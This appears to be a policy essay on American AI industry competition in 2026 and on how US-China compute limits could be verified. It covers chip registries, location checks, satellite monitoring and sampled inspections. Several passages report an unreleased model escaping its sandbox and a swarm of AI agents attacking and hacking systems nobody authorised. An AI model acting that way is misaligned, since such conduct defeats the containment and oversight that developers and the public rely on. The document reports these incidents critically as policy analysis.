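In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the difficulty of proving that a model is below a danger threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. These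 problems are real, but they had existed for some time. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason for the change, because its business was growing and the commitment might one day have stopped it from selling its next model.

In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers objected that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. More than a thousand people signed within a week. They included accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the signers can't all have had the same complaint.

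### The exchange on limits

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where engineers test it. Simple race models don't predict such a pause. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that he hoped competitors would slow down too. An agreement between them might break antitrust law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* pointed out, because competitors who jointly hold back their products look much like a cartel.

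In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman supported him and thought that preserving confidence in American companies justified the sacrifices safety would require.

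On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that "this is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI argued that without common rules, careful laboratories would fall behind. It said its own pause, which it dated to September, had come "at a real competitive cost".

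The proposed yardstick, perplexity, came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his call for shared limits a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training on large amounts of writing, and lower scores are better. At each step in a text, the tester records the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of one) that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options.

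Even honestly reported perplexity scores may not be comparable. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, an equally good model has twice the loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 becomes 16. Companies would have to agree on a text and a unit before they could agree on a limit. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

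Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve as well. He was "eager to collaborate" and agreed that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems by rewarding success. He thought companies could also game the measure, and that a cap on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

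Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It found that, among open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (range 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

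A cap on American laboratories would also erode their lead over China. If they advanced at 52 percent of their normal speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a seven-month American lead would last about 15 months, and a three-month lead about six. These estimates are slightly low, because Chinese developers who copy American work would have less to copy. Still, an agreement among American companies would solve the problem of competition among them while making the problem of competition with China worse. In February, Kaplan had cited competitors as the reason to drop a promise to pause, but in December he was helping to design a limit for all of them. The two positions are consistent if he had objected only to stopping alone.

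### Which rivalry is it?

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman made their proposal, describes "commercial, national, and human" views of AI development. It presents competition between companies as a source of progress and choice, and describes countries as having a growing stake in possessing the most capable systems. Amodei, by contrast, blames companies for the pressure to cut corners, writing of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he gives China's form of government as a reason for not stopping: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

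This suggests that commercial competition determines how carefully a company behaves from week to week, while the rivalry with China rules out the most drastic remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attributes most of this to money. He describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and preparing to sell shares, when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A rule that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader, which is a reason to distrust Anthropic as the rule's author but doesn't make the rule a bad one.

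Timing is a better test than motives of whether Chinese progress loosened American safeguards. If it did, the safeguards should have loosened when Chinese developers seemed closest to catching up.

| Decision | Direction | How close China seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Biden order, January 2025 | Looser | Well behind; few Americans had noticed R1 |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Looser | About seven months behind |
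| Trump cancels the signing, May 2026 | Looser | "We're leading China" |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Tighter | Kimi K3 had just prompted headlines that the lead was gone |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Tighter | An expert called the gap "narrow and fragile" |

Americans loosened their rules when China looked furthest behind and tightened them in the two months after it looked closest, which is nearly the reverse of the prediction. Five decisions can't support much of a conclusion, and the summer's accidents are enough to explain both decisions to tighten. Still, anyone who believes that Chinese progress drives American recklessness has to explain why the largest American pause came within weeks after the most alarming Chinese release of 2026.

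Competition between companies is a better explanation than rivalry with China. In February 2026 Anthropic's closest competitors were American. In January Lin Junyang of Alibaba had put a Chinese company's chance of overtaking the leaders within three to five years at under 20 percent, though Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Nobody has published the executives' reasons, but OpenAI launched a new personal assistant on the day the report appeared, and an assistant competes with other American assistants long before it affects the balance of power with China.

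The rivalry between American companies can't be separated completely from the rivalry with China, because companies use the second to win the first. A company that wants fewer rules at home will get a better hearing in Washington if it talks about China than if it talks about its market share. The US government could settle a race between American companies with a law, but it couldn't settle a race with China that way. Amodei now asks for such a law, which would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development.

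### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic makes the most developed case that being ahead helps with safety. In *2028*, it argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI, and that they mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. A large lead gives a country time to stop and check its systems, which a narrow one doesn't. Amodei also thinks that a leading company can pull others towards better habits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

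Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the size of the American lead. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could take that time without giving up the lead. If China doesn't slow down, an extra year of caution shortens the lead by about a year, even if the delay is spread out. Most estimates put the present lead at between three and eight months, and less copying by Chinese developers might stretch it to a year. Amodei would keep the export controls, which might widen the gap, but his plan fits comfortably only within the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

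Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei roughly agree on the length of the lead, but they disagree about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe, and nobody has good evidence on that.

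Other critics object to the pursuit of a lead itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to hold China back risk a conflict and undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how China would react if it saw an overwhelming American advantage coming. China might hurry, steal or sabotage, any of which would shorten the time the lead was supposed to provide. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

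If being ahead allowed more caution, leaders would sometimes use their lead to slow down. The US government has not done so. In January 2025 it treated a threatened lead as a reason to hurry, and in May 2026 it treated a comfortable one as a reason not to "get in the way" of it, so the size of the lead isn't what decides the policy. OpenAI did use some of its lead to slow down in 2026, but only after one of its models had escaped. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 between Amodei's two essays on slowing down. The release wasn't hypocritical, because he had been careful to define pacing so that it didn't mean halting technical progress, but it wasn't evidence of restraint either.

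Better evidence would be a company that was ahead, had suffered no accident, and delayed a training run for a stated period while it finished a named piece of safety work. Evidence for the other side would be proof that Chinese officials or developers dropped a precaution because of something the Americans did. The softening of the 2023 chatbot rules comes closest, but it has at least two other explanations.

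## Agreements between the rivals and how they could be verified

American companies can agree on limits among themselves, but only the two governments can settle what happens if one country slows down and the other doesn't. Their officials have been meeting about AI since 2023, but the two sides have put no more than a page in writing.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and both governments promised official talks on AI in their written accounts of the meeting. Officials held those talks once, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had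 objected to American restrictions.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents met in Lima, and both governments' accounts of the meeting recorded their agreement that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the most specific promise about AI that the two countries have put in writing, but it included no means of verification. It was also easy to make, because the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and there was no sign that China wanted a machine to make the decision.

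President Trump discussed guardrails for AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Fudan University (2026) was more positive, saying the meeting moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework".

A near-accident may have influenced talks between the US and China more than the summit did. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), retells a CNN story about American military analysts who used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story on 18 September, and American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York two days later. Wang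 infers from the dates that the two events were connected, but neither government has confirmed this.

China's commerce ministry said the New York meeting included the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump played down the Washington summit that followed. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying China wanted the same.

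Both governments nevertheless published two commitments from the summit. They would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it beside the White House version. The two versions are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

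Neither text defines an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as "light on details". According to Wang, the channel was still a concept in late September. The two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and China had not named an office to take the calls. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before they have to use the line. Past experience supports them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

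The talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 produced even less in writing. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Trump gave no details, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also warned against regulation that could hamper innovation. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports Xi's call for both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but no reply from Trump on the subject.

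The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further agreement, about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that they must be involved before a major operation begins. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. The Chinese account includes neither version. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

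### Why negotiators would count chips

None of these promises limits how powerful an AI either country may build. To verify such a limit, inspectors would need something they can count, and most of what goes into a model is hard to count. A researcher can carry an algorithm in their head, and training data and a model's finished weights are easy to copy.

Chips can't be copied the way software can, and few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Production records from fewer than ten companies would therefore probably account for almost every new AI chip in the world. Inspectors could also check the chipmakers' records against the memory makers', because each chip needs a known amount of memory.

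The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it judges a country's plutonium accounts by whether that much could be missing. The equivalent for AI would be the number of chips needed for one forbidden training run.

### How big a secret training run would be

Suppose the two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the other's inspectors are present. That is about three times the estimate for Grok 3. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs 6.8 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations a day, so the forbidden run would take

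10²⁷ / (6.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 14.6 million H100-days

A country could reach that point with 146,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, or 40,000 running for a year. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as many chips.

China's estimated stock was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and should be about 3.6 million a year later. The cluster for the 100-day run is 7 percent of the earlier stock and 4 percent of the later one. Inspectors who had found 90 percent of China's chips therefore could not rule out such a run, because the other 10 percent would be enough for it. They would need to find more than 96 percent of the later stock, or almost 99 percent if China was willing to take a year to train its model.

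The same cluster equals only about 1 percent of the 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025. China would therefore need a much more exact count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones, and American companies would have to disclose more about their chips than Chinese companies would.

Existing estimates are far too imprecise for either purpose. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by nine times the size of the cluster.

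Every year, better algorithms shrink the cluster that a cheat needs. The table gives a low and a high case for the yearly gain.

| H100-equivalents needed for the same model in 100 days | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 146,000 | 146,000 |
| After one year | 49,000 | 15,000 |
| After two years | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| After three years | 5,400 | 150 |

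In the fast case, one standard Nvidia rack would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding it. The fast case is probably too pessimistic, because some of the best algorithms save much less compute on small runs than on large ones, and because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. Even so, negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and an agreement based on counting chips would work only for a number of years.

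### Finding the chips

Proposals for verification usually start with a registry of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which every owner tells a central regulator how many chips it has and where they are, and updates the entry whenever it sells some. Inspectors could compare the registry's totals with manufacturers' production records, which would work well for chips made after the agreement began. The United States and China have no shared registry like this.

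Older chips are harder to account for, and smuggled ones are the hardest. An American amnesty might persuade Chinese owners to declare many of the smuggled chips, since they have generally broken no law at home. American officials would find an amnesty hard to accept after years of prosecuting smugglers, but they would learn how many chips were hidden.

An early product can already check a chip's location. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back. A reply in 5 milliseconds would put the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't establish where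 the chip is, because networks are often slow.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could locate its chips. A smuggler would not install it, and could disconnect the chip anyway, so the method works best when a registry already lists the chips that should respond. Both sides must also trust whoever made the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features in its H20 chip, which the company denied, and Americans would be just as suspicious of a key inside a Huawei chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving some of this work to a few experts from each country, under security strict enough to keep chip designs from leaking.

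Satellite monitoring is the most mature check, and it requires neither government's consent. A site with 146,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 300 megawatts if it were as efficient as Huawei's campus at Horinger, nearly twice what the computers at Horinger draw now. Public satellite images were enough to follow Horinger's construction, so a government with better satellites would almost certainly notice a site of that size.

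Overhead imagery could miss twenty sites of 15 megawatts each. China has hundreds of large data centres, and from above a small AI cluster looks much like a building full of ordinary servers. Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical, but in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of chips that exchanged updates 500 times less often than usual, with little loss of quality. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model that way across twenty sites, though anyone trying to evade a treaty would have a strong reason to try.

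Electricity records would help show whether a data centre is training AI or answering customers' questions. Training tends to draw steady power day and night, while answering questions uses the most power when customers are awake. But a state could hide training by mixing the two kinds of work, and access to a rival's grid data is still only an idea.

### Checking what a cluster has computed

Counting chips doesn't show whether a declared cluster is being used to answer questions or to train a forbidden model. To learn that, inspectors would have to go inside the data centre, as they have done at weapons sites for decades in other kinds of arms control. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases up to 18 times a year and counted warheads that were covered to hide their design. There have been no such inspections of AI data centres.

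Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. Suppose China registered all 3.6 million H100-equivalents and secretly used 146,000 of them, or 4.1 percent, for the forbidden run. If each registered chip counted as one H100, the chance that k randomly chosen chips would include none of the misused ones is (1 − 0.041)ᵏ, which falls below 5 percent at about 73 chips. In the United States, inspectors would need to sample about 290 for the same confidence. This result is encouraging, but it depends on two conditions. The misused chips must be in the registry, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about, and each chip must keep a trustworthy record of what it ran.

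Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed such a record in 2023. A chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a full transcript of each training run, including the data, the code and regular copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors would first check that the fingerprints from the chips they sampled matched a declared run. They would then choose a few stretches of the transcript at random, repeat that training on a computer they trusted, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy.

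Researchers have tried parts of this on small models. Even when a developer is honest, a repeat run rarely matches the original exactly, because chips add numbers in varying order and round the results differently, so inspectors have to decide how large a mismatch to accept. Developers would also be handing over their most valuable secrets, so the repeat run would have to take place on a jointly guarded computer that could report only a pass or a failure.

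*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But the paper also found that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not gone through serious attempts to break it. The methods that rely on people need no new hardware, but an engineer in either country who reported a secret military project to a rival would risk prison or worse.

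A more distant idea is to alter existing chips so that they are useful only for running finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* outlines how this might be done with new firmware, better chip security and probably a licence that the chip needs to keep operating. If this worked, neither side would have to watch those chips closely. It would leave a large gap, though, because the altered chips could still do much of the work of reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a model spends much of its time answering practice problems, which uses a chip in the same way as answering customers.

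### Military computers

Neither country is likely to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre. The simplest compromise would give each side an allowance of chips that nobody inspects. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 292 days, perhaps long enough for other evidence of it to come out. If efficiency tripled in a year, training a model of the same ability would then take 97 days, so the allowance would have to shrink along with the limit.

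The agreement Bessent described is harder to verify than any limit on training. Counting chips can't show whether an officer approved a strike, or read anything before approving it. In the cargo ship case, for example, people were involved throughout, and most of them believed the chatbot.

### Who gains from a freeze

The main political objection is that a freeze favours the country that is ahead. If both countries stopped adding AI chips tomorrow, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China for as long as the agreement lasted. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi answering an American request to slow down by saying that if the Americans are worried about their AI, they should "do something about it".

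The objection has some historical support. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. The treaty restrained a costly naval race for more than a decade, but Japanese nationalists saw the ratio as a humiliation, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

Which side gains from an agreement depends on what it limits. A cap on the size of training runs, or on what models can do, would be the same for both countries. American developers would reach it first and have to wait, and Chinese developers would catch up some months later. The leader would lose most under such an agreement, so American companies' proposals for shared limits are hard to reconcile with staying ahead of China. Washington would probably prefer limits on chips, and Beijing would probably prefer limits on models.

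Even a freeze on chips would do China little harm at first. Its share of the world's compute would probably fall over the next few years without a freeze, because its factories are short of memory. The harm would come after 2028, when that shortage should ease. A freeze of two or three years might therefore suit China quite well, but agreeing to a ten-year freeze would come close to conceding the AI race.

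In return, the United States could offer China chips that can run AI models but not train them. China needs chips to run models if it is to spread AI through its economy as planned, and these would meet much of that need without helping it train a rival system. This is the most promising bargain on paper, but nobody has built such chips, and after years of American controls China may not want to rely on American chips on any terms.

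Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly proposed a freeze. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) called one unlikely but did not rule it out, because fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda.

### What other countries can contribute

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. That is true of the models, but other countries have more say over the hardware. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold the sales records that any registry would be based on. Malaysia and Singapore control ports through which many of the missing chips seem to have passed. If these governments began keeping compatible records now, the two rivals could later use them to check each other's declarations.

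Smaller countries could also supply inspectors and host the guarded computer on which they would repeat training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests both American and Chinese models, although China might not regard a close American ally as neutral. In September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China preferred the United Nations to play the central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. He added that China was ready to keep talking to the United States directly.

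Countries that join an agreement could also share export controls, so that a company would need a licence from an international authority to sell AI chips to anyone on a common list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a country could sign the agreement, receive its chips and later break the agreement with the chips still in its data centres.
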